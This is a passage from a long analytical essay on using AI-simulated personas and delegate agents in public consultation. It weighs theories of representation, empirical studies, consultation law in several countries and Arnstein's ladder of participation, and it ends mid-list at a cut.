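Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the objection while being more sympathetic to simulation. He thinks a language model might help people reason about justice, because it contains many human viewpoints without having a social position of its own. He also thinks well-tested simulations could help policymakers anticipate objections and notice hidden unequal burdens in a proposal. But he argues that people have "political standing" as well as opinions, and that a government with a duty to consult a community can't fulfil it by asking a model. He calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

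The organiser of a simulated panel is like a ventriloquist, controlling how the personas are built and then presenting their words as somebody else's. But a politician's speechwriter also writes words for another person to say, and few people mind. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's account of representation helps to identify the difference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. On the descriptive view, representatives resemble the people they represent. On the symbolic view, they stand for those people as a monarch stands for a country. On the substantive view, they act in those people's interests. The formalistic view concerns the arrangements that make somebody a representative. Its two parts are authorisation, which is how representatives get the role, and accountability, which is how the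 people they represent can make them answer for what they do in it.

Accuracy tests measure whether a simulated panel resembles the public. A panel could also serve people's interests, if a persona's complaint about walking distances led the council to keep the disabled parking. The objection is that the people represented did not give the panel its role and cannot correct or dismiss it. No resident has adopted a persona's words in the way that a politician adopts a speechwriter's words, by reading them out and answering for them at the next election.

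The problem is most obvious when a persona imitates a particular person. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned public video recordings of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and municipal council sessions into transcripts that identify each speaker, then trained personas on them. Human evaluators often found it hard to tell simulated excerpts from real ones. Such simulations could help researchers study how these meetings work, but a woman who speaks at one public meeting has not agreed to let someone else decide what she would say at the next. A convincing imitation would also make it harder for her to disown words attributed to her.

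### Assembly members, advocates and absent residents

Supporters of simulation can reply that many accepted representatives also lack authorisation. Nobody elected the 471 South Koreans who completed the deliberation over the Shin-Kori reactors, and the rest of the public could not remove them. If representatives had to be elected, no citizens' assembly chosen by lot would qualify.

This reply shows that the objection can't simply be that nobody voted for the personas. But assembly members are part of the affected public and can speak for themselves. They can decline the invitation, reject the options on offer, or tell a newspaper that the chair cut them off. Each member of a 471-person assembly therefore has a standing that no persona in a panel of the same size has. At best, a panel could resemble the public as closely as an assembly does, and the Shin-Kori simulations did not.

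Advocates are a closer comparison, because they often speak for people who are absent and never chose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes speaking and advocating on others' behalf in its basic definition of political representation. A homelessness charity may oppose a scheme on behalf of people who have never heard of it, and most of us would be glad that it did. But the charity speaks under its own name and risks its reputation. Homeless people can contradict it in public, and the council can't rewrite its submission. When the council runs a persona instead, it chooses who speaks for the people affected and can replace that speaker partway through the consultation, even though it has an interest in the outcome.

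The reply works better if the advocate runs the panel. The charity could use personas to draft objections, check them with the people it works with, and submit the ones those people recognise. It would then be responsible for the result, as it would be for a junior employee's report.

An advocate may also claim to know what is good for people better than they do. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old distinction from political theory to AI representatives. A delegate does what constituents would do, while a trustee follows their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the electors of Bristol in 1774, but those electors could choose somebody else at the next election. Residents have no such control over the organiser's personas. They haven't given the personas instructions to follow as delegates, and they can't withdraw their trust from them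 as trustees.

The third reply is that most people affected by a plan never come to a meeting about it. If no renters attend, a renter persona that raises an objection takes nothing away from anybody, provided the meeting still goes ahead. Future residents can't authorise anyone to speak for them. This is a good argument for adding personas to a consultation, but a weak one for treating them as the absent people's voice. The council could knock on the renters' doors. If the minutes record that "renters supported the scheme", they hide the fact that no renter took part, and the council has less reason to find out why. The minutes could instead record that no renters came and list questions from the simulation to ask them.

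An organiser also cannot assume that absent people would want a machine to stand in for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical proposal for artificial delegates that learn how people vote and replace them when they miss a round of participatory budgeting. It also describes an experiment in which people delegated their decisions in a game about a shared risk. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, possibly because the gains had been so unequal. Although the game differs from a budget vote, the finding is a reason to ask people before delegating for them.

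### Agents that answer to the person they represent

The objection is much weaker when a person appoints the machine. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes a vision of many software agents, "each controlled by its own human", that could vote on separate policies so that citizens don't have to choose between whole party programmes.

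The experiment tested only whether language models could make the predictions such agents would need. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a pool of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues trained six language models on half of the volunteers, then used the models to predict each remaining volunteer's choices from their demographic details and political leaning. The best model, Llama-2 7B, was right 76.68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also beat a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals.

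At that rate, an agent casting 20 such votes would get about five wrong. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree. Some also changed many answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. These models are old, and Gudiño and colleagues said at the time that language models were not ready for full use in such a system.

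The predictions were more useful for estimating the group's overall opinion. Responses from a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised that share to about 75 per cent. Doing so can improve a small survey, but none of the volunteers instructed an agent or saw how it would have voted for them.

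Jarrett and colleagues, whose models wrote criticisms of the Habermas Machine's draft statements, give a more exact definition of a good digital representative. It doesn't have to repeat what the person would have said, as long as the process ends equally well for the people taking part. In simplified form:

error = difference between (expected approval of the result when people act for themselves) and (expected approval when representatives act for them)

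The data came from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in 1,662 small groups. The models were trained on 1,332 of these discussions and tested on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, given the participant's original opinion, also warned against a tax so severe that people would leave.

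This is a sensible definition for testing a decision process, but it leaves out standing. The Habermas Machine tends to disregard unusual criticisms, so a lone dissenter's representative could say almost anything without changing the result. It would still count as a good representative under the formula, even though the dissenter had lost the chance to put an objection on record. Jarrett and colleagues say human endorsement is the firmest basis for judging a representative, but the participants had no control over the models that spoke for them.

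Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built a public website that gives people this control. They complain that people in ordinary simulations cannot "see, sanction, or correct" the systems that imitate them. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, keeps a written record of the user's views and can join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion for each discussion and ranks the statements that the group might adopt. The user can edit the record, rewrite an opinion or withdraw it, and the site then recalculates the group's choice. A weekly email shows the user the recent action most likely to have misrepresented them.

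Few people used these powers. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. They had reason to look, because opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Correcting an agent's record changes only what it writes afterwards, so the user has to find and fix each earlier mistake separately.

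Checking an agent carefully may not be enough either. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents that expressed their preferences about home energy. Each person corrected a description of themselves, compared their agent's answers with their own and refined the agent where the two differed. Fell then gave the people and their agents a new set of questions, and the agents' answers matched some people's closely and other people's hardly at all. The people never saw this comparison, and at the end of the same survey ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

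People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did, and the agents took strong positions more often. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. The owners worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid. No owner could have noticed this, because each saw only one agent. A council that collected the agents' votes would see more support for its proposal than residents felt, even though every vote came from an agent that somebody had approved.

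Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and people's own answers to unfamiliar questions can change from week to week. But Fell's explanation, the "overtrust engine", is plausible. People who help build an agent see it improve and recognise details from their own lives in its answers, so they trust it on questions nobody has tested.

An agent's status still depends on who controls it. Suppose a council's twin of a resident and the resident's own agent use the same interview and model, and give the same answer about the bus lane. The resident can silence their own agent, change its answer after talking to a neighbour, or dismiss it and go to the meeting themselves. That control makes the agent their representative, even if it gets their views wrong, just as a bad lawyer still represents a client. The council's twin does not represent them, however accurate it is, because they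 have no such control over it.

That control means little unless the resident knows when the agent is acting. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that shareholders receive a notice of each vote their AI representative casts, with its reasons, and be able to correct it. Most of Fell's participants similarly would give general consent to the use of their agents, but then expect to be told about each use and be able to opt out. A council could notify the resident before it counted the agent's answer, and record an abstention when the agent had no information about the resident's view.

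Who supplied the agent would also matter. Some of Fell's participants said they would distrust one from an energy company. If the council provides the agents for a consultation on its own bus lane, chooses the model and writes the general instructions, residents control only the parts the council lets them see.

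## Whether a simulated panel can meet a legal duty to consult

A council that simulates its residents instead of consulting them may also be breaking the law. In many countries, authorities must consult before making certain decisions, and people who were not properly consulted can ask a court to cancel the decision. No court, statute or official guidance appears to have addressed whether simulated respondents can satisfy such a duty. The Californian bill SB 1159 comes closest. It would specify that an AI system is not a member of the public, but it covers comments sent to agencies, not panels that agencies run. However, the reasons judges have given for requiring consultation leave little room for a panel to replace it.

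### Haringey's council tax consultation

The leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), concerns a council that asked many people the wrong question. From April 2013, councils had to replace a national benefit that paid poorer households' council tax with their own schemes, and central government gave them about 10 per cent less money to do it. Haringey, in north London, proposed to pass the whole shortfall on to working-age claimants, who would lose about a fifth of their support. The law required it to consult anyone it thought likely to have an interest in the scheme. It hand-delivered a booklet and questionnaire to all 36,000 households that received the benefit and gave them almost 12 weeks to reply.

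The booklet presented the loss of support as the inevitable result of the government's cut. It didn't mention that Haringey could raise council tax, spend less on services or draw on £76.8 million of reserves, although about a quarter of English councils later absorbed the whole shortfall in such ways. The main question was whether the reduction should apply equally to all working-age claimants, and 43 per cent of respondents agreed while 44 per cent disagreed. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses suggested finding the money elsewhere. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful, but thought it would by then be disproportionate to order Haringey to repeat it.

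If Haringey had put the same questionnaire to a panel that predicted every household's answer correctly, the result would have been 43 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against. The consultation would still have been unlawful, because the fault lay in what the council had told people.

One real respondent, the anti-poverty campaigner Paul Nicolson, rejected the council's premise. He wrote that households who had paid no council tax could not afford the £300 or so a year that Haringey now wanted from them. The council replied that his email was unclear about which group he wanted to protect and how he would make up the shortfall. The exchange later appeared in the judgment.

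Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* reproduces Lord Wilson's three purposes for a fair consultation. It leads to better decisions, because the authority receives all the relevant information and tests it properly. It avoids the sense of injustice people would otherwise feel. It also reflects "the democratic principle at the heart of our society", which mattered especially in this case because the scheme applied to the whole borough.

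A simulated panel could help with the first of these purposes. It does not serve the second, because a household that loses £300 a year without being asked has no reason to feel better if a model predicted its complaint. It also does not give residents a part in running their borough. Lord Reed reached the same result for a different reason, which is even less favourable to simulation. In his view, Parliament had imposed this particular duty to ensure that the public took part in the council's decision.

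### The four Gunning principles

English courts judge consultations by the four Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case in which a judge cancelled the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must explain its reasons well enough for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond, and give them adequate time to do so. It must also conscientiously take the results into account when it decides. The Supreme Court endorsed all four principles in the Haringey case.

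The requirement to consult at a formative stage exists so that residents can influence a proposal while it is still open to change. A simulated panel does not give them that chance, even if the council runs it before settling anything.

Giving information to a persona doesn't inform anybody either, although a panel might have helped Haringey write a better booklet. If the council had asked personas an open question about how to deal with the shortfall, some would probably have suggested using the reserves, and an officer might have noticed that the booklet left out this option. Personas given the council's own questionnaire would probably have accepted its premise, as nearly all the real households did. Lord Wilson added that members of the public, and perhaps particularly poorer people, may need more specific information than a professional body. Because a model can process difficult text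 easily, an organiser can't use it to find out whether a leaflet is clear enough for these readers.

Simulation's largest saving seems to be time, because a panel answers in minutes. Residents use the weeks of a consultation to hear about the proposal, talk to their neighbours, take advice and sometimes collect evidence. The man in Foxborough who commissioned his own traffic study needed more than an afternoon to do so, and a persona could not have commissioned it for him.

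Conscientious consideration is the hardest requirement for a panel to meet. Councillors could study a panel's output carefully and still not have considered anything a resident said. A related problem can arise when a council does hold a consultation but uses software to summarise the responses for decision-makers. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that decision-makers who rely on an AI summary that omits or misdescribes what people said have not conscientiously considered the responses. The institute sells training on the subject, but its reasoning follows from the principle. It would apply more strongly to a report that mixed personas' objections with residents' without distinguishing them.

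The institute makes a similar point about the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as disability. A completed assessment may not meet that duty if it contains undetected AI errors. A council could use a persona of a wheelchair user to think of questions about its bus lane, but it would be unwise to cite the persona's satisfaction as evidence that wheelchair users will be able to board.

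A council's lawyer could answer that the law is more flexible than this. Lord Reed warned against a "mechanistic approach" and said that a duty to consult may call for public meetings or only for written views, and may cover everybody or just a few named bodies. Courts are also reluctant to intervene over imperfections. Local Government Lawyer reports a case on a council's experimental traffic orders in which the judge thought parts of the consultation could have been better, but found that it passed the legal test because nothing had gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the whole process. The court did find fault with how the council had considered the responses.

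This flexibility covers how an authority consults people. In every form of consultation that Lord Reed lists, someone outside the authority learns of the proposal and can reply. A council that replaced all its consultees with personas could not defend this as an imperfect consultation, because it would not have consulted anyone.

### Duties in other legal systems

Other countries' duties differ in who holds the right and in how much the authority owes them.

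| Duty | Who holds the right | What the authority owes them |
|---|---|---|
| English statutory consultation | People the statute names, or those the authority thinks likely to have an interest | Reasons, adequate time and conscientious consideration |
| US notice-and-comment rulemaking | Any interested person | Notice of the proposed rule, a chance to comment, and a reply to significant comments |
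| Japan's public comment procedure | Anyone | Normally at least 30 days, full consideration, and published results with reasons |
| Aarhus Convention | The public, with stronger rights for those affected or with an interest | Early participation while all options are open, and due account of its outcome |
| Canada's duty after *Haida Nation* | The Indigenous nation whose rights or claims are at stake | Consultation in good faith and, where appropriate, changes to the decision |

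Using a simulated panel to predict public comments looks most promising in American rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to let interested persons participate by submitting "written data, views, or arguments". An agency has to answer a good argument no matter how many people make it, because comments are not votes. If a model could list every argument in advance, an agency might question whether it still needed a comment period.

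However, the Act gives the opportunity to people, whether or not they have anything new to say. A model would probably also give the agency an incomplete list, as GPT-5 did in the rulemaking test by Spangher and colleagues. And unlike a persona, a person harmed by a rule can go to court and show that the agency ignored a significant comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on computer-generated comments in 2021, but it concerns comments that outsiders submit.

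Japan has a similar statutory procedure for rules made by national agencies. 汪's (2025) *情報化社会における住民参加の課題と展望（上）*, a study of resident participation in an increasingly online Japan, explains that an agency must publish its draft, accept opinions for at least 30 days unless it gives a reason for a shorter period, and then publish those opinions with its assessment of them. 汪 criticises the procedure for allowing only one exchange, since nobody can reply to the agency's reasons. A simulated panel would not provide even that one exchange with the public.

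The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that Britain and most other European countries have joined, covers environmental decisions such as permits for power stations and motorways. A bus lane would rarely qualify by itself, though a wider transport plan might. The treaty requires governments to let the public submit any comments, information, analyses or opinions "that it considers relevant". With a simulated panel, the organiser makes most of the decisions about what is relevant when it writes the prompt. Environmental groups that meet national requirements count as having an interest, and members of the public concerned can challenge a permit in court. If a government only predicted their views, they would have no chance to submit comments and would have a strong reason to sue.

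Canada owes its duty to consult to particular peoples. In *Haida Nation v British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult once it knows, or ought to know, of a potential right or claim that its decision might harm. The case concerned a licence to cut trees on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the Pacific coast that the Haida had long claimed. The court rejected the province's argument that it owed the Haida no consultation until they had proved their title in court.

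How much consultation the government owes depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm might be. For a weak claim, it may be enough to give notice and discuss the concerns raised. For a strong one, the nation may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision and receive written reasons. The court required both sides to act in good faith and the government to be willing to change its plans where appropriate, but it did not give the Haida a veto while their claim was unproven.

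Two hundred Haida personas could not receive this consultation on the nation's behalf, because the duty is owed to the Haida collectively and they have their own institutions to speak for them. Even an accurate account of their views would not meet the duty. In a later case, *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the government's approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, partly because officials had mostly written down Indigenous nations' concerns and passed them to ministers. The officials had heard these concerns from the nations themselves, but the court still wanted a real dialogue in which somebody with authority could respond. A simulated panel can at most produce similar notes, without officials having met the nation.

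### Arguing that consultation would have changed nothing

A simulated panel's predictions might also affect whether a court grants a remedy. Since 2015, English courts reviewing a decision have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the authority's mistake. They can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. A council that had skipped a required consultation could therefore produce a simulated panel, show that its personas had raised nothing new, and argue that the decision should stand.

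A similar argument could be made under Japanese law. 汪 describes a 1975 Supreme Court case about a bus company's application, in which the court found the official hearing flawed but upheld the decision because a proper hearing would not have changed the result. American judges have been less receptive. In *Sugar Cane Growers v Veneman* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a complete failure to invite comments can't be harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect.

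From what is known so far, the panel would be weak evidence, because it may well have missed the objection that mattered. The court also needs to know how the councillors would have reacted, which the panel does not show. In Haringey, responses to the consultation helped persuade the council to protect disabled people from the cut. To predict that outcome, a panel would have had to produce the argument, and somebody would have had to predict that the council would accept it.

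Better models could nonetheless weaken people's legal position. The more reliably a panel predicts objections, the easier it becomes for an authority to argue that failing to consult people made no difference. Judges could resist that argument by giving weight to Lord Wilson's other two purposes, which a correct prediction does not serve, but no case has yet required them to choose.

### What official guidance covers

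Published government guidance on AI in consultation mostly concerns what officials may do with responses from real people. In summer 2023, Britain's Department for Transport commissioned three-hour workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. The department's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports that by the end most participants were comfortable with officials using AI to analyse consultation responses. They were more doubtful about AI drafting replies to letters, because they didn't trust it to respond with empathy to someone who was upset.

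The participants approved on condition that the results were accurate, that a human checked them and remained accountable, and that they got the fullest disclosure on offer. The researchers expected people to hold an AI system to a higher standard than they would a civil servant. The workshops discussed software that reads what the public has written. Nobody asked the participants whether software could write the responses in the public's place, so the research does not show that they would approve of simulation.

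The government has since moved ahead with that narrower use. When Consult sorted the responses to a Scottish consultation, its results were nearly identical after experts had reviewed them, according to *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), a press release from the science and technology ministry (DSIT). The ministry hopes to save officials 75,000 days a year, all of it in analysing responses after people have sent them.

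*先端技術と民主主義のあり方を考える研究会 報告書* (2024), a report from the Japanese prefecture of Tottori (鳥取県), sets out ten principles of digital ethics for local government, which a group of experts drew up over seven meetings. The first is that a community should debate and decide its own affairs on the basis of its residents' will. The report says that every area has realities an algorithm could never find, and that authorities should listen widely to people's actual voices before reflecting them in policy. It says staff should go and look for themselves, and suggests that they observe how residents behave or spend time with them.

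Another principle forbids authorities to base a decision solely on an AI system's output. A person has to check the output, take responsibility and make the judgement. Tottori's interim rules of August 2023 were stricter and barred staff from using AI-generated content to set the prefecture's policies or make its decisions. Read literally, they would stop an official from basing a policy on a simulated panel, though they were not written with panels in mind.

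Some members of the expert group thought such a rule could go too far. One argued that AI is useful for brainstorming, because an employer who told a member of staff to think of 100 ideas before going home would be guilty of harassment. Another concern in the same discussion was that busy staff would paste in whatever the system suggested. The final principles distinguish the decision from the work that leads up to it, and allow AI in that earlier work if it is safe. An official in Tottori could therefore probably use personas to look for gaps in a draft, but could not present the personas' agreement as the will of the residents.

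### Where the law leaves authorities free

Many public decisions carry no duty to consult. Lord Reed said in the Haringey case that English common law contains no general duty to consult the people a measure may affect. The duty must come from a statute or from an expectation the authority created, for example by promising to consult or by consulting regularly in the past.

Before a duty to consult arises, officials can discuss options among themselves, commission a consultant or test ideas on personas. Developers usually have similar freedom before they apply for permission, though some kinds of project carry their own requirements. The law is looser still in Japan, where 汪 finds that most online participation outside the public comment procedure has no legal basis, so authorities decide whether and how to offer it. Nothing in that account would prevent a Japanese town from holding a virtual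 citizens' meeting without inviting any residents.

This freedom has limits. English courts have held that an authority that chooses to consult must do so properly, even if no law required it to consult. A council that announced a voluntary "consultation" on its bus lane and then ran a simulated panel could therefore be in more legal difficulty than one that announced nothing. If the council has asked residents about every traffic scheme for 20 years, they may also have a legitimate expectation that it will ask them about this one, and switching to personas would not remove that expectation.

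The stage of the work matters as well as its legal label. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation specialist, separates exercises that set a direction or explore options from those that settle a hard choice. It says AI tools that analyse small groups' conversations are well suited to the first two, but people with very specific interests must be able to take part in the third. The case for letting them take part is stronger when the panel is simulated, because the tools in the post all start from real conversations and a simulation does not. One tenant with an unusual lease may have the fact that decides the matter, and the panel's organiser would not have known to include her.

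The PSC suggests that once officials have developed a policy further after a consultation, they can bring the respondents' "voices" back in as synthetic representatives. An English authority needn't consult again on small adjustments, so using personas for these doesn't deprive anyone of a consultation they are owed. But if the proposal has changed fundamentally, the courts require a fresh consultation. The respondents gave their views on a different plan, and a simulation of their views on the new one is the authority's guess.

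### When the panel settles the decision first

Using a simulated panel early carries a risk of predetermination, the legal term for making a decision before consulting on it. An authority may open a consultation with a preferred option, and since the Localism Act 2011 a councillor's earlier statements don't by themselves prove a closed mind. But the authority must still be willing to change course. If it has already decided, the consultation is unlawful however many people reply.

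Officials can easily settle a question without noticing, as the Haringey case shows. The council's cabinet approved the plan to reduce claimants' support in July 2012, seven weeks before the consultation opened. The cabinet report had rejected absorbing the cost because that would have meant cutting services. In the consultation booklet, the council then asked households how to share out the loss.

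A simulated panel could lead the council to settle more of the decision in those seven weeks. The council might test its bus lane on 200 personas, move a loading bay, test it again and watch support rise from 48 to 57 per cent. By the time residents see the scheme, officials will feel that they have already heard the objections and dealt with them. If 60 per cent of real respondents then oppose it, officials can use the panel's results to explain this away by saying that the people who reply to consultations are unrepresentative. That may be true, but the council would still be discounting what residents told it in favour of figures it had produced itself.

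A council could also use the same tool to shape what it asks residents. It could test ten versions of its leaflet on personas and publish the one that drew the fewest objections. Even if every sentence were accurate, the leaflet could hide the alternatives as thoroughly as Haringey's booklet did, except that the council would have done so deliberately.

The council could lower the risk by running the panel on several options, asking only what the council had overlooked, and not calculating a percentage in favour. It could also tell residents how it had used the panel and publish the personas' objections, so that people could say which were wrong and what was missing.

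A council also has a selfish reason to be careful. Public authorities in England have a duty of candour when somebody challenges them in court, so it may have to disclose prompts and results that bear on the case. If Haringey's personas had suggested using the reserves in July, and the council had left that option out of its August booklet, its own files would have shown that it knew about the alternative before it told 36,000 households that their loss was inevitable.

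## Simulated panels on each rung of the ladder

English law makes a council consider what residents say but seldom gives them a share of the decision, so the council can meet all its legal duties and still build exactly what it first proposed. Arnstein's ladder measures the last of the five jobs of participation, which is constraining the decision. A simulated panel's place on the ladder therefore depends on what the people affected can make the organiser do.

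### Whether a panel has a rung of its own

A simulated panel contains no citizens, so nobody in it can gain or lose power. This suggests that a panel's rung is the rung of the process in which it is used.

Suppose three councils run the same 200 personas on the same proposal and get the same list of 40 objections. The first council reads the list and announces its decision. The second publishes the list a month before a public meeting. The third gives it to a joint board on which residents hold half the seats and can block the proposal. The simulation is identical in all three cases, but the residents' power ranges from none to a veto.

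However, a council that runs a panel privately and asks nobody is doing desk research, like modelling traffic, which isn't on the ladder at all. The panel reaches the bottom rung only when the council presents it as evidence of the public's involvement or support.

A panel can also change the process around it. If the first council cancelled a planned meeting once it had the list, its residents dropped from consultation to informing. The effect can be subtler. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that a simulation can make a political question, such as who should bear a cost, look like a technical one. Authority then moves towards the modellers and whoever commissioned them, because people who can't examine the model's assumptions have to defer to those who can. Even the residents on the joint board could lose some of their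 power this way if only officials understood how the list was produced.

### Simulated support, soothing messages and leaflets

In the best-documented case of simulated opinion presented as public backing, the American non-profit advocacy group Heartland Forward (2026) announced a "massive, bipartisan groundswell of support" for maternal health reform in March 2026 and called it "A Clear National Mandate". The figures came from Aaru, the start-up whose simulated findings Axios published. According to the announcement, nearly 60 per cent of Americans "report direct or secondhand experience" of complications in pregnancy or childbirth, but no Americans had reported such experience to Aaru for this research.

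The announcement describes the method only in a note near the end. The note calls it "simulation-based polling" that involved "surveying general-population adults", which many readers would take to mean interviews. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a summary of the results, explains more clearly that Aaru simulates people, but it also claims that the method is not subject to bias. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) has since added that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, but still reports what "a majority of people" trust.

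The announcement resembles manipulation, Arnstein's first rung, because it promotes a programme by citing the supposed backing of people who had no part in it. That would be true even if a real survey found these policies popular, as it might well do. Heartland Forward doesn't make the decisions, but it was using the figures to press those who do. It could honestly have said that a model predicts about 79 per cent support for more federal funding and that nobody had been interviewed. It would have had to drop the claim about people's experiences, because simulated personas have no experience of pregnancy.

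Therapy, the second rung, is harder to recognise from outside. Suppose a council turns its angriest letters from shopkeepers into personas, then tests 20 replies to find the one that leaves the personas calmest. The council keeps its scheme the same and treats the shopkeepers' anger as the problem. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated focus groups for political parties, proposes banning three manipulative uses outright: designing attacks with simulations of another party's voters, tuning messages to discourage people from voting, and refining disinformation. None of these bans would stop the council, because its replies may be entirely true.

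The council's exercise is dishonest because it invited objections and then tried only to win over the objectors. The council could put the same personas to decent use. If their answers suggested that shopkeepers were angry because nobody had told them where vans would unload, the council could add a loading bay or say plainly that there won't be one. A political party that tests slogans is in a different position, since voters know it wants to persuade them.

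On the informing rung, a council might test a leaflet on personas, as Singapore's Echo team did with a draft announcement. Edits that make the leaflet clearer can also make it more persuasive. In the Lausanne experiment by Hausladen and colleagues, people who watched narrated videos remembered more than people who read the same facts, and they also endorsed the project more often in their written feedback (68 per cent against 53). A council should therefore choose its measure of success before it starts. Scoring each draft by whether readers could name the costs, the alternatives and the way to object can make the leaflet more honest, whereas scoring it by approval tests how well it persuades. Under either measure, residents still only receive information.

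### Predicted opinions and synthetic seats

Consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, requires asking people for their views. A council that predicts residents' views instead of surveying them is therefore not consulting them, even though it ends up with the same kind of percentage. The polling aggregator 50+1 (2026) makes this distinction in its policy on simulated polls. It excludes them from its averages, even when they mix personas with real respondents. It grants that simulations may come close to real opinion and have many uses, but its main objection is that they infer what voters would say instead of talking to them, as a poll does.

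50+1 also warns of a feedback loop in which simulations learn from polls, polls come to include simulations, and actual opinion gets lost. Something similar could happen inside a council. Luo and colleagues warn that once a simulation enters the policy record, later decision-makers can treat it as an established baseline, however provisional it was. The communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), fears that leaders will take their idea of public opinion from AI and then reflect it back to the public. For example, a town might start to believe that its residents want cycle lanes because the council keeps saying so.

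A council can still honestly use predicted opinion as a working estimate for a minor choice on which it would never have paid for a survey. It should call the estimate a forecast rather than consultation, date it, and replace it when real answers become available.

Placation, the fifth rung, gives residents some seats but not control, and AI lets an organiser fill seats with simulated residents instead. Novelli and colleagues describe mixed discussion groups in which an AI agent argues for a minority view that no human member holds. A council could similarly add two simulated renters to an advisory panel of nine real residents. If the residents vote 5–4 against a scheme and both simulated renters vote for it, the council's additions change the result to 6–5 in favour.

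A synthetic seat can do harm even without a vote, because the council may stop looking for a renter to fill it. The persona may not contribute much either. Novelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which AI participants in focus groups often gave general or stereotyped views, and their new ideas soon levelled off over repeated sessions.

A simulated renter could reasonably take part as a reminder of who is missing, much as the personas in *The Empty Chair* did for students. The council would have to label it as simulated, give it no vote, let the human members decide when to use it, and keep a seat open for a real renter. Novelli and colleagues treat hiding an AI participant from the others as presumptively unacceptable, even though people may speak differently when they know one is present.

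### When residents run the simulation

Partnership requires more than showing residents the results. Luo and colleagues distinguish a community that reviews a finished simulation from one that helps choose the scenarios, the people to model and the outcomes to measure. They also want developers to check a model against what residents report about their own lives, and to count any mismatch as the model's failure. Counting every mismatch this way goes too far, since people can misjudge their own behaviour (drivers may well underestimate how often they drive). But the rule rightly makes modellers responsible for explaining a mismatch.

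Residents' groups can do this kind of work. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in Montreal in which 30 community organisations helped build a dataset about inclusive public space. The organisations' 634 concepts became six criteria for comparing AI-generated images of streets and other public places, and the resulting 37,710 comparisons were used to retrain an image generator. At a later workshop, residents preferred the retrained model in 700 judgements, preferred the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Mushkani argues that cities should treat such neutrality as a sign that something remains unsettled, rather than force it into a score.

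The model was an image generator, not a panel of personas. The organisations could have shaped every criterion and still had no say in what the city built. Mushkani therefore also proposes rights to contest how a city uses AI in public space and to obtain recourse.

Suppose a residents' association has an agreement with the council like the one in Philadelphia. The association hires its own modeller, bases personas on its members' accounts, and finds that the council's design leaves night-shift workers with nowhere to park. It checks this with some night-shift workers and proposes a different layout. The council has to respond because it can't proceed without negotiating. The simulation has helped the association as the planners on its payroll helped the Philadelphia group, but the bargaining power comes from the agreement, without which the association's report would be just another consultation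 submission.

The association could misuse the panel too, by telling the council that 2,000 residents backed its layout when it had simulated them. This would be manipulation by residents. With delegated power, residents could also decide whether anyone runs a panel and on what terms. Under citizen control, a neighbourhood corporation is the organiser, and its leaders may be as tempted as any council to consult personas instead of their neighbours.

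### Rules for moving from personas to people

Novelli and colleagues give the most detailed rules for when an organiser should stop simulating. Their decision matrix is for party strategists choosing between simulated and real focus groups, and starts with the group's purpose. In "Mode 1", a party wants to see how people form and justify their views by talking to each other. In "Mode 2", it wants to compare messages, test how they hold up in different scenarios, or find out which assumptions matter most.

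The matrix then considers how much damage a wrong answer could do. R0 is internal learning, R1 covers limited and fairly reversible choices such as scheduling, and R2 covers choices whose errors would spread widely or cost a lot, such as paid advertising. The last dimension is how closely the method is tied to real people:

- **G0:** personas based only on a prompt
- **G1:** personas anchored in real data
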